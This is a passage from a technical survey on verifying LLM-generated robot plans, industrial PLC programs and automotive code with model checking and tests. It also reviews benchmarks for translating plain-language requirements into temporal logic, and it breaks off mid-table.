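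The list that the manager deployed at 0.822 meets the requirement by only 0.022, so it might fail if the floor is slightly more slippery than the model assumes. Volk and colleagues describe a remedy in which the model checker takes a range for each probability and uses the least favourable values. This would make the guarantee safer, but fewer lists would pass.

The features are also a limitation, since someone has to invent them for every new kind of problem. `risky` and `closer` already contain much of the information a good controller needs. Arya and colleagues wrote only one vocabulary for each problem, so their results don't show how the LLMs would do with features chosen by someone less experienced. A poor feature should only make lists fail the check, as long as the robot and the model compute it the same way.

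The requirements were formulas from the start, and the LLM received them with their thresholds in the prompt, so the experiments did not test translation from plain language.

Each collision bound in the formulas covers only the way to one goal, whereas someone who asks for a robot that "avoids the obstacle at least 70% of the time" probably means the whole run. If a collision doesn't end the run, a robot could collide in 30% of runs on each of the three stretches and still pass. If the three risks were independent, only 0.7³, or about 34%, of its runs would be free of collisions.

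### Checking an LLM's decisions state by state

Few other studies apply probabilistic model checking to LLMs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes none that uses it in this form on LLM agents' plans. It has been possible for simpler tasks since at least 2025, when Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb checked LLMs that choose every action themselves (*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*). Their program describes a state to the LLM in words, reads the chosen action from the answer, and repeats this for every state the LLM's choices can lead to. It fixes the random seed so that the LLM always gives the same answer in the same state. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of failure.

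The LLMs were small enough to run on one computer, and most did badly. In Frozen Lake, a player crosses slippery ice on a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. With rule lists from four of the five LLMs, the player fell into the water with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for reinforcement learning.

The fifth LLM, Mistral, had a failure probability of 0, but its policy could never reach the goal. The goal is six moves from the start, and Mistral's choices led to only four different states. The numbers of states and transitions match a player who always answers "up" and slides along the top edge forever. The formula required safety but not reaching the goal, so Mistral's policy had the same fault as an adaptation manager that farms all game.

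Asking an LLM about every state is also slow. Checking one of the LLMs on Frozen Lake, which has 17 states, took over four hours. Once an LLM has written a rule list, PRISM can check it on far larger models without calling the LLM again.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) also has the LLM write the controller in advance, but as a neural network. The LLM reads the model and the formula and writes every number in the network, without any training. With two newer and much larger LLMs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, all 18 networks for three problems reached the best possible probability on the first try. On Frozen Lake that probability is 0.822, as good as the earlier reinforcement learning result.

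In one problem, a taxi has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Gross also gave the six networks for this problem a third job, and two of them completed it with probability 0. They had met their requirement, which covered only two jobs.

In a stricter version, the taxi must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel until both jobs are done. The LLMs met this requirement in all six runs. In one run, the LLM revised a working network to match a list of optimal actions. The share of states with an optimal action rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. A mistake in one state is enough to cause this if the taxi always passes through that state, while mistakes in states it never visits have no effect. The LLM repaired the network after one round of feedback from the model checker. This was the only one of the 24 runs that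 needed such a repair, so the study provides little evidence of how well the feedback works.

### Plans whose requirements start in plain language

A few systems include the translation step that Arya and colleagues left out. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) is one, built for everyday planning such as cooking for a dinner party. An LLM drafts a plan, while other LLM calls extract the user's rules and translate them into LTL and then into PRISM's language. The system translates the rules back into English, and the user confirms them or asks for another attempt. A model checker then checks the plan against the confirmed rules, and the LLM gets up to three tries at the plan. Users can also set how strict each rule is, but the checker may then skip the less strict ones.

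Twelve people tried the system and rated it more useful and satisfying than the LLM alone. They also thought its plans were better, but the study did not measure whether the plans were correct. In a version that didn't let users confirm the rules, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because the system kept mistranslating their requests.

Asking users to confirm an English version of a formula helps only if the two match. In one test scenario, a counsellor has to take family members from a waiting room to another room one at a time, without leaving certain relatives alone together. The example formula that guides VeriPlan's translator has the form "those relatives are not in the waiting room together, until everyone is in the waiting room". Everyone is in the waiting room at the start, so the "until" is satisfied at once and no plan can violate the rule. An LLM might still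 translate the formula back as "these relatives are never left alone", and a user would have no reason to object. Participants' own requests may have produced better formulas.

In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) check missions for a farm robot with no user in the loop. One LLM writes the mission and another writes an LTL formula from the same request, and neither sees the other's work. A program generates example runs that satisfy the formula, and an LLM from a different company judges whether they fit the request. If they do, the model checker SPIN checks the mission against the formula.

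Missions with explicit wording, such as "less than 30°C", succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts. With vaguer wording, such as "low", 19 of 25 attempts succeeded, and two of the five missions worked only 40% of the time. Four missions from farmers succeeded in all 20 attempts. The approach also did well in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), where GPT-5 translated plans and their expected behaviour into formal models and formulas. The resulting verdicts on simplified planning problems had an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that combines missed and false detections.

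But two LLMs can overlook the same thing. One farmer asked the robot to plant 300 feet of seeds in a row, in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. Both LLMs had the field's dimensions, yet the robot would have driven off the edge. Zuzuárregui and Carpin limited their formulas to a part of LTL that excludes "always" but includes "until", so the requirement "the robot is in the field until the mission ends" would have caught the error. The farmer hadn't asked for that, presumably because it seemed too obvious to mention.

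## Industrial control programs under formal checks and running tests

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that controls machinery such as conveyors, pumps and robot arms. Engineers were model-checking PLC programs years before LLMs could write them, and several companies now use LLMs for this kind of code. There is therefore evidence from practice as well as from simulations.

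A PLC works in a repeating scan cycle. In each scan, it reads and stores the sensor values, runs its program once, and sends the results to the motors and valves. The program can remember values from earlier scans, such as whether an alarm is on. In a trace of a PLC, each step is one scan. Many of the programs are written in Structured Text, a language that resembles Pascal.

### From a requirement to a property

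PLC engineers usually call a formal constraint a property. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, give a small example in which a lamp has to be on when the input PB1 is on and the input PB2 is off. One line of code is enough: `LED := PB1 AND NOT PB2;`. An engineer could check it with PLCverif, a tool from the physics laboratory CERN, in four steps:

1. The engineer picks a sentence pattern, such as "if α is true at the end of a scan, then β is true as well", and fills in variables from the program.
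2. PLCverif translates the sentence into temporal logic.
3. PLCverif turns the program and the scan cycle into a mathematical model and simplifies it.
4. A model checker such as nuXmv finds a sequence of inputs that violates the formula, shows that none exists, or fails to reach a verdict.

For the lamp, the formula is `G ((end ∧ PB1 ∧ ¬PB2) ⇒ LED)`, where `end` is true only when the program has just finished a scan. Without `end`, the formula would also apply in the middle of a scan, when LED might still have its old value.

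This property is too weak on its own. If an LLM mistakenly wrote `LED := PB1 OR NOT PB2;`, the program would pass, because the formula requires the lamp to be on in the right situation but never requires it to be off. If a second property required the lamp to be off in every other situation, nuXmv would find a violation in which both inputs are off and the lamp is on.

PLCverif has been in production use since 2019 and is the most mature open-source tool of its kind, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026). It reads Siemens' version of Structured Text. PLCs have four other standard languages, but Darvas, Majzik and Blanco Viñuela argue in *PLC Program Translation for Verification Purposes* that Structured Text can represent all of them for checking.

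Engineers can also write requirements in the structured English of FRET, a NASA tool that translates each sentence into temporal logic. Ádám, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2023) connected FRET to PLCverif in *From Natural Language Requirements to the Verification of Programmable Logic Controllers* and tried the combination on two critical systems at CERN. FRET can't express some requirements, such as counts of events over time. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* that people also still have to rewrite ordinary requirements in FRET's English and match each term to a program variable. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024, do this work instead. On nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin, it was 46.5% accurate, about the same as NASA's tools.

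### Earlier systems that generate PLC code

In LLM4PLC (Mohamad Fakih and colleagues, 2024), an LLM writes a formal model of the planned design, which a model checker then verifies. The final code can still differ from the design. Agents4PLC sends the code itself to PLCverif, and if the user supplies no properties to check, an LLM writes those too. With GPT-4o, it produced programs that met at least 80% of the properties for 14 of 23 tasks. *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the differences between manufacturers' versions of Structured Text. The paper reports that over 90% of its programs compiled on 914 tasks, and that 78% passed the formal checks on the 23 tasks from Agents4PLC.

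Liu and colleagues classed 10 of the 101 properties for those 23 tasks as trivial, because those 10 refer to assertions that the reference programs don't contain.

### SemaPLC and its two sets of tasks

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from the Chinese manufacturer Midea and its robotics subsidiary KUKA. An LLM agent reads the existing project, writes the program and reviews it against a checklist. It then compiles the program and runs a test copy, setting the inputs and comparing the outputs with the requirement. Any edit cancels all earlier passing results, so the agent can't deliver code that differs from the code it checked.

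The researchers compared SemaPLC with its three predecessors, using seven LLMs. They checked 117 small, self-contained programs against formal properties that the agents never saw. In another 65 tasks, the LLM had to add a section of control logic to an existing plant project, and the researchers ran the result.

A program passes a function task if nuXmv confirms at least 80% of the task's properties. The tasks have 607 properties, or about five each, so a program that satisfies four out of five passes, even if the fifth requires a motor to stop in an emergency. SemaPLC's mean pass rate of 72.6% therefore includes programs that may not meet their whole specification.

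For each project task, the program runs through up to six scenarios, including normal operation and sensor readings beyond their limits. The dynamic score is the average share of outputs whose recorded values exactly match those of a hidden reference program. A program that doesn't compile or run gets zero. The reference program serves as the specification, and it can be too strict, because a program that behaves acceptably but switches a valve one sample later gets no credit for that output. The score also leaves out alarm and fault outputs, so it doesn't reflect errors in them.

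The table shows the means over the seven LLMs.

| System | Function tasks passed | Project programs that compile | Structural score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 58.7% | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 81.5% | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 71.2% | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 89.4% | 81.6 | 52.2 |

SemaPLC's advantage almost disappears with GPT-5.5, the strongest LLM in the comparison. With that model, SemaPLC passed 82.1% of the function tasks, compared with 79.5% for AutoPLC, and its dynamic score was 65.4, compared with 63.6 for Agents4PLC. The researchers did not measure how much results vary between runs, so leads this small may be due to chance.

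### Errors in the properties

The 117 function tasks came from a later version of the Agents4PLC benchmark. Before using them, Tu and colleagues had PLC engineers audit them in three rounds. The engineers found defects in the properties or other judging material of 43 tasks. After a further review, the researchers had revised 53 tasks in total.

The defects included wrong constants, thresholds that the requirement didn't support, duplicates, contradictions and tautologies. Every program gets a point for a tautology, and even a correct program loses one for a contradiction. Some requirements were themselves unclear, and the researchers rewrote those too.

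This is the most direct evidence so far that formal properties often fail to express what people meant, even in a benchmark built to judge correctness. The audit also required engineers who could read the formulas. If a property contains a wrong constant, an LLM that repairs its code until it satisfies the property will put that constant in the code.

### Programs with timers

An on-delay timer turns its output on only after its input has been on for a set time, for example so that a fan runs before a burner lights. Tu and colleagues measured how often PLCverif and nuXmv returned a verdict on 1,293 programs delivered by SemaPLC.

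| Programs | Number | Properties | Properties with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers or decimal numbers | 916 | 4,653 | 75.7% |
| With decimal numbers | 345 | 1,845 | 87.0% |
| With timers | 32 | 174 | 0% |

All 174 properties of the programs with timers were inconclusive, mostly because the tools didn't support a construct or couldn't translate the program. The 72.6% pass rate counts inconclusive verdicts as failures, even though they don't mean the program is wrong, so it may understate how many programs were good enough. However, the 80% rule makes the requirement easier to meet.

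The gap comes from these tools, not from formal checking in general. *ESBMC-Arduino* describes a newer verifier, ESBMC-PLC+, that models timers scan by scan. Until such tools are more widely used, running tests may be the only automatic check on a timer.

### Structural checks and executed behaviour

The structural score in the SemaPLC results comes from 502 simple checks of the source text, such as whether it contains a certain number or calls a certain function. The systems rank differently on this score than on the dynamic score. Among the three predecessors, LLM4PLC had the highest structural score and the lowest dynamic score. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC had the lowest structural score of all four systems and the highest dynamic score.

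Part of the difference arises because a program that doesn't compile can still contain the right numbers and calls. But compilation failures don't explain all of it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more of AutoPLC's project programs compiled than SemaPLC's (95.4% versus 89.2%), yet AutoPLC's dynamic score was lower (45.7 versus 57.4).

Tu and colleagues also added SemaPLC's checks one at a time, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The dynamic score was 23.1 with no checks, 30.3 with the checklist review, 43.7 once the agent could also compile, and 54.1 with running tests added. The share of outputs with wrong values rose from 2.1% to 24.4% over the same steps, because programs that had previously failed to run or lacked the output now produced values to compare, not because the code got worse.

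A refinery task shows the kind of mistake that only running the program revealed. The controller has to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow is low and 2500 when the flow transmitter is faulty. If both happen, the fault takes priority. The programs from LLM4PLC and AutoPLC didn't compile. Agents4PLC's program compiled, but it set the value for the fault first and then overwrote it if the flow was low. SemaPLC's first draft also compiled, but it used the same fixed setpoint for both causes.

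| Situation | Required | Agents4PLC | SemaPLC's first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow only | 500 | 500 | 2500 |
| Transmitter fault only | 2500 | 2500 | 2500 |
| Both | 2500 | 500 | 2500 |

The agent found its mistake by forcing the low-flow input on. It expected an output of 500 but observed 2500. It then made the setpoint depend on the cause, recompiled the program and reran the tests, which passed. The other outputs in the table were derived from the code, not measured.

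Each program is wrong in only one of the three situations, so Agents4PLC's program would have passed a test of low flow alone, and SemaPLC's draft would have passed a test of both conditions together. A model checker would cover all three situations, if the properties were right. The obvious properties, "low flow ⇒ setpoint = 500" and "fault ⇒ setpoint = 2500", contradict each other when both conditions hold, so the low-flow property needs "and no fault" added to its condition.

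### Programs in a simulated plant

Forcing an input shows how a program responds to a sensor value, but not whether the machine would ever produce that value. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connects generated programs to simulated plants, in which each command moves the equipment and the equipment's new state determines the next sensor values. Its 100 tasks have 473 test conditions, which differ in details such as starting positions and response times.

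When GPT-5.5 wrote programs for these tasks on its own, it succeeded in 61.1% of the conditions in the matched run. Within adapted versions of the four systems, the rate was 63.0% with AutoPLC, 57.9% with LLM4PLC, 55.4% with SemaPLC and 52.9% with Agents4PLC. None of these rates differs significantly from the matched run in statistical tests, so there is no sign that the extra checking helped. This conflicts with the SemaPLC study, in which GPT-5.5 passed 71.8% of the function tasks without SemaPLC's tools and 82.1% with them. Kim and colleagues' adaptations may have weakened the systems, but the two studies also measure different things.

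Difficulty affected success much more than the choice of system did. In three runs on its own, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 84% of the easy and medium conditions but only 24.5% of the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. Some programs completed the task but broke a safety rule, for example by moving a device when an interlock should have prevented it.

A formally verified program can still be useless, as one program from Agents4PLC shows. It controlled a gripper that had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. The input X22 turns on when the receiver has the workpiece, but the program treated X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready and waited for it before opening the gripper. The workpiece couldn't arrive until the gripper released it, so the simulated gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans in each of the three conditions.

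An LLM had also written the properties, and they contained the same misreading, that the gripper may open only if X22 is on. The program satisfied them. The model checker had no model of the plant and let every input take any value at any time, so it checked runs in which X22 came on by itself. In Jackson's terms, the program met its specification for the machine's signals, but the environment could never produce the signal the program required.

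If the requirement "the gripper eventually opens" had been added, this program would have failed the check, because X22 might stay off forever. But without a model of the plant, many correct programs would fail it too, because they also wait for sensors that the model checker allows to stay off.

Such cases may be uncommon. Agents4PLC's programs passed all their formal checks for 11 of the 100 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 plant conditions. All three failures were in the gripper program. The success rate across all its programs was 52.9%. However, tasks that are easy to verify are probably also easy to program, and the formal check timed out on 69 tasks.

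### Reports from companies

KUKA has built SemaPLC into its engineering software. Tu and colleagues write that a typical custom project takes about one person-month of PLC programming and debugging, and that reports from several internal projects show an average time saving of 45%. This figure comes from the companies themselves, and the paper doesn't give the number of projects or explain how the time without the agent was estimated. Tu and colleagues also quote an engineer whose team finished an urgent job in one day, before anyone had tried the code on site.

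*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) summarises higher figures for Spec2Control, which draws control diagrams from plant descriptions using function blocks from the manufacturer ABB. In 65 test cases, 98.6% of the connections were correct, and engineering effort fell by 94–96%. However, the connection figure measures only structure, and the SemaPLC results show how much structural and behavioural correctness can differ.

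Kersting and Benndorf's assistant writes code for a machine that sorts metal discs by colour. They gave the LLM the list of inputs and outputs, the variable names and existing programs, but they also had to explain where the magazines of discs are, what their sensors mean and which way the conveyor runs. The engineer has to confirm each deployment to the machine. Kersting and Benndorf have not yet measured whether the information about the plant improves the code.

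Truck and car makers have tried formal and rule-based checks on LLM-written C code. Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024) found in *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* that LLMs could produce formally correct code for modules at the truck maker Scania without any feedback. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports mixed results from two more Scania modules. For a module that protects an electric truck's gearbox, the verifier proved the reported programs from both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. For a module that warns of low steering fluid, the verifier timed out on all three reported programs, although it had proved the version Scania's engineers wrote.

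Writing the specifications and proving the engineers' versions took about two person-weeks per module. The steering-fluid module has 88 lines of C and 271 lines of specification. The researchers struggled to formalise its requirements because the original text was poor and relied on unwritten Scania conventions. They settled the ambiguities by reading the existing code, which wouldn't be possible for a new module. The specification may therefore have inherited mistakes from that code.

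At the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, nine developers spent two weeks using an LLM assistant with separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code on their own projects. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifying tool was narrowly voted the most used, with four votes to three for each of the others. Developers also ran it on code they had written themselves.

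The automated scores in that study came from programs that search the code for patterns inspired by automotive coding standards. On C code, the best LLM setup had 1.22 violations per function, compared with 2.45 for AUMOVIO's already shipped code. The checkers give a function a better score if it tests for missing data, even when the calling function has already done so. Experienced engineers leave out the repeated test to save memory and time, so the lower count doesn't show that the LLM's code was safer. The study didn't measure whether the generated functions met their requirements. Only one of the nine developers said that the assistant's code always followed the rules, so they seem to have been more cautious than one would expect from the scores.

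## Benchmarks of translation from plain language to temporal logic

In the gripper program, an LLM misread the same sensor in both the code and the property, so the formal check found nothing wrong. If LLMs write the constraints as well as the code, it matters how often they misread a requirement. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which pair each sentence with a reference formula that counts as the right answer.

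### Scoring a translation

Different formulas can express the same requirement. For example, `F a` and `true U a` both mean that `a` eventually happens. A fair score therefore compares formulas by their meaning rather than their syntax. Two formulas are semantically equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy both.

A program can use automata to decide whether two LTL formulas, φ and ψ, are equivalent. An automaton is a machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it, and every LTL formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. To compare φ and ψ, the program builds one automaton for "φ and not ψ" and another for "ψ and not φ". If neither accepts any trace, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, any trace that one of them accepts satisfies one formula but not the other. For endless traces, the program uses Büchi automata, which accept a trace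 if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, give an example of a plausible but wrong translation by GPT-4o. The requirement is that when an aircraft or spacecraft's navigation is in its valid mode, the output will be set to one of four computations. With "set" standing for "the output is one of the four", the two formulas are:

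- GPT-4o: `G (valid ⇒ set)`
- Reference: `G (valid ⇒ F set)`

They disagree on a trace that starts like this and then stays as it is at step 3:

| Step | Valid mode | Output set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes |

The reference formula is true because the output is set two steps after the start, but GPT-4o's formula is false because it requires the output immediately. Every trace that satisfies GPT-4o's formula also satisfies the reference, so GPT-4o's formula is too strong. A checker using it would reject a controller that takes a moment to choose a computation.

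A score like this is reliable only if the reference formulas are correct, and another of them in the same paper is doubtful. The requirement is that a system with two navigation modules must use a weighted average of their angles, unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference is `G (dual ⇒ (average U (single ∨ gps)))`. Under the strict meaning of "until", a system that correctly uses the average forever, because GPS never returns, violates the reference. GPT-4o wrote `G ((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) ⇒ average)`, which allows that run. The researchers counted this as an error, but GPT-4o's formula fits the requirement better on that run.

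Automata can be used to compare two formulas only if both use the same names for the same things. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) concerns a logic about what groups of agents can achieve. A good translation may name the agents or events differently from the reference, so an LLM judge evaluates any translation that isn't identical to the reference.

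### Random formulas and fixed templates

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a benchmark whose formulas are much more varied than those in earlier benchmarks. They generated random formulas with a program and kept 897 that differed in meaning and were neither impossible nor trivially true. They added 578 more by rewriting some of these so that each "not" sits next to a basic statement. A program turned each of the 1,475 formulas into stilted English by fixed rules, and three LLMs each paraphrased the result, which gave 5,900 pairs of a sentence and a formula. The sentences contain placeholders such as "prop_1", so they test only whether an LLM gets the logical structure right.

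The table shows the share of translations equivalent to the reference, for the new benchmark and for the requirements in VLTL-Bench, an older benchmark. "Examples" means the prompt included a few sentences with their formulas.

| LLM | New, no examples | New, examples | Older, no examples | Older, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
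| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 69.0% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Bayat and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of several kinds of complexity. The strongest predictor was the size of the formula's smallest automaton. An increase of one standard deviation in that size was associated with about 56% lower odds of a correct translation. The corresponding drops were about 35% for the length of the shortest equivalent formula and about 23% for the depth of nested temporal operators. The length of the English sentence hardly mattered once the model included the other measures.

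These scores don't show how often an LLM would mistranslate an ordinary requirement, because the test requirements were generated at random. One example in the researchers' prompts requires a robot in the green region to always stay in the yellow one. The trend is more informative than the averages because it suggests that requirements with several nested conditions need more careful checking than simple ones.

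Human corrections to the benchmark also raised the scores. Reviewers checked a paraphrase only if none of the five LLMs had translated it correctly, and they rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases. This raised the average score without examples by 9.3 points, from about 48% to 57%, and the average with examples by 10.7 points. The corrections were probably justified, because the LLMs that paraphrased the sentences could easily have changed their meaning. But every reviewed paraphrase already counted as a failure for all five LLMs, so correcting it could only raise scores.

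*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures, of about 95% to 100%, for T5, a small model trained specifically to translate into temporal logic. Its benchmark, VLTL-Bench, contains thousands of sentences made by filling 43 templates with different actions and objects. With so few templates, a trained model can do well by recognising which template a sentence came from. GPT-4.1-mini, with prompts from the translation system nl2spec, got 88% to 92% on the same sentences.

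Accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 68%, but the greater difficulty of the newer formulas can't explain most of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, which did about equally well on both benchmarks without examples. Some of the gap probably comes from unstated conventions. VLTL-Bench has a sentence of the form "if a holds and b holds next, c holds in the step after that", and the reference applies this at every step, although the sentence doesn't include "always". In one of Bayat and colleagues' prompt examples, a similar "if" sentence applies only at the first step. An LLM can't tell from the sentence alone which convention the benchmark uses, but a model trained on similar pairs can learn it.

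Both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have stronger successors, which would probably make fewer logical mistakes but still wouldn't have access to unstated conventions. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), a smaller test, suggests that most of the difficulty comes from a few requirements. Six LLMs each translated 15 free-form requirements five times. Success rates averaged about 75% but ranged from 17% to 100% across requirements. For 12 of the 15, every LLM produced a correct formula at least once in its five attempts. For the hardest requirement, only two of the six did. Repeated attempts therefore help a great deal if someone can pick out the correct formula.

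*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) sorts formulas into four bands by depth and reserves a tenth of each band for testing, so results can be reported separately for simple and complex formulas.

### Linking symbols to the system

A checker can't use a formula about `prop_1` until someone specifies what `prop_1` refers to in the system. English and colleagues divide the work into three parts. Lifting finds the phrases that describe basic statements, translation turns the rest of the sentence into logic, and grounding links each phrase to a variable or event in the system. In one of their warehouse sentences, a robot has to "drop off the long chair to the loading dock", and the correct grounding is `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`.

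Grounding was by far the weakest part. In a search-and-rescue setting, the best LLM linked 82% of the phrases correctly. In the warehouse, which has 80 kinds of objects, the best result was 34%, and no LLM linked every phrase correctly in more than 13% of the sentences. The warehouse may be unusually hard, since few people would call a bench a long chair or a wine glass a "glass for alcoholic beverage". The LLMs were also small or old, such as GPT-4.1-mini.

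With the best method for each part, 46% to 60% of the complete translations were correct. These figures may be too high, because they are almost identical to the scores from a test that checks only whether a formula accepts one good trace and rejects one bad trace. A formula can pass that test without being equivalent to the reference, which would explain how 46% of the warehouse translations counted as correct even though so few had every phrase linked correctly.

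Grounding is easier when the LLM can read a model of the system. In *Formalizing and validating properties in Asmeta with Large Language Models*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT the model of a clock, including its variables `sec`, `min` and `h`, and asked for a property stating that when the minutes reach 59, they are 0 in the next state. ChatGPT answered `AG (min = 59 implies AX (min = 0))`, in which A means "on every possible run". The names are right and the formula matches the request, but the request itself was wrong. Each step of this clock is at most one second, so `min` stays at 59 for at least 60 steps, and a correct clock violates the formula.

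### Synthesis from a translated formula

Bayat and colleagues also tested translation as part of a complete system that turns instructions into controllers for a simulated two-wheeled vehicle. No LLM writes the controller. The system computes it from the formula in these steps:

1. Before any instruction arrives, a program divides the space of possible vehicle states into a finite number of cells and works out which cells each command could lead to.
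2. An LLM translates the instruction into LTL.
3. The system turns the formula back into English by fixed rules, and the user accepts or rejects it.
4. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, builds a Büchi automaton that keeps track of progress towards satisfying the formula.
5. A program combines the automaton with the cells and treats the result as a game. The controller picks a command, and the environment picks the next cell from those that the command could lead to. The program computes the winning set, which contains every position from which the controller can satisfy the formula whatever the environment does.

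For the test, the researchers replaced the placeholders in their benchmark with coloured regions that the vehicle could visit. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.4% of these instructions correctly, compared with 68% of those with placeholders. An LLM had again paraphrased the instructions, so some of the drop may come from paraphrases that no longer matched their formulas.

Among the correct translations that the synthesis program supports, 97.3% gave a controller that could win from at least one position, and all of these controllers satisfied their formulas. Therefore, at most 47% of the instructions led to a controller that followed them, and nearly all the failures came from translation. The share is probably lower than 47% because the program didn't support some correct translations.

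Synthesis leaves no code to repair and covers every behaviour of the model, while the Dragon Hunt loop covers only two games. But the guarantee holds only if the vehicle starts inside the winning set. The program also requires a deterministic automaton, in which each state and input lead to at most one next state. Some ordinary requirements, such as "eventually the robot reaches the blue region and stays there forever", have no deterministic Büchi automaton.

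A more serious disadvantage is that the controller follows the formula exactly, so no separately written code can disagree with the formula and reveal a translation error. Only the user's review of the English version can catch one, and the 48.4% figure doesn't account for that review.

### Breaking requirements into parts

GPT-4o often identified all the basic statements in a requirement but combined them wrongly. Ma and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that turns towards the sun and one that controls propulsion. GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic statements but got only 43.8% of the temporal logic formulas right.

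The Req2LTL system has the LLM break the requirement into a tree instead of writing a formula. The outermost layer states when the requirement applies, such as "always" or "in this mode". Inner layers contain connections such as "if … then" and "until", and the branches end in basic statements such as "temperature > 50". A program checks that the tree is well formed and converts it into LTL by fixed rules, so every formula has valid syntax.

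| Version, with GPT-4o | Correct formulas |
|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4% |
| No check of the tree | 84.8% |
| No tree | 65.2% |
| Tree written in one go | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 43.8% |

The tree helped only when the LLM built it layer by layer. Writing the whole tree at once gave worse results than using no tree.

Req2LTL did no better on older academic benchmarks, which use short, regular sentences, than a rival system that got 65.2% on the spacecraft requirements. Gains on easy benchmarks are therefore little evidence of better performance on industrial text. The spacecraft test also left out requirements with explicit times, such as a response within 5 seconds, because LTL has no operator for them. Controllers often have such requirements. Two experts decided which formulas were correct, and the doubtful reference for "unless" suggests that some of their decisions were debatable.

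### Grammar, examples and consistency

Companies may not want to send confidential requirements to an outside provider. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, tried to make small open models good enough to use on a company's own computers. Their system adds four aids:

- A grammar restricts the model's output, token by token, to valid LTL.
- The prompt includes stored examples that resemble the new requirement.
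- A parser reports any remaining syntax errors back to the model.
- A satisfiability checker looks for contradictions between the formulas.

On 70 requirements, the best combination of aids raised the share of correct formulas from 68.5% to 78.6% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 7.1% to 40.0% for Mistral-7B. Most of the improvement came from the examples. When the researchers gave Qwen the grammar without examples, 97% of its formulas had valid syntax but only 50% were correct, fewer than with no aids.

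The stored examples also inflated one result. On 36 hard sentences from an older benchmark, Qwen got 75% right, but 15 of the 36 had the same structure as one of the stored examples. Without those examples, accuracy fell to 50%. Accepting other reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences raised it to 64%.

One such sentence is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." In the reference, the condition means that a and b don't both hold. Without a matching example, the model translated it as neither holding, which is at least as natural a reading. Changing the formula stored with the matching example changed the model's answer. A company could record its own conventions in such examples, so that the system translates "followed by" or "unless" the same way every time.

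The consistency check once exposed a mistranslation. The requirements were that every request must be granted, that no request shall be granted, and that some request will be made. These contradict each other, and the checker reported a conflict, but the formulas it identified were "there are never any requests" and "there is a request at some point". The model had translated the second requirement as `G ¬request` instead of `G ¬granted`. The check would not have caught a wrong formula that was consistent with the others.

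### Comparing candidate formulas

The automata that score a translation against a reference can also show exactly where two candidate translations differ. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses this to correct formulas without a reference translation. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each write two candidates. For each candidate, a program finds short traces that only this candidate accepts, and traces that it rejects but another candidate accepts. An LLM judge then decides whether each trace fits the original sentence. Gemini and Kimi revise their formulas using these verdicts until the candidates agree closely or the system reaches its round limit.

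Judging one trace is easier than writing a whole formula. In the navigation example, the judge would only have to decide whether the output may appear two steps late. The method can't help if all the candidates contain the same mistake, because then no trace distinguishes them and the system stops immediately. Saha and colleagues found that all four candidates sharing a mistake was much rarer than all four being right.

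The table compares the system with ordinary prompting of the same LLMs, with the same number of examples.

| Test set | Ordinary prompting | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL | 86.2% | 87.8% |
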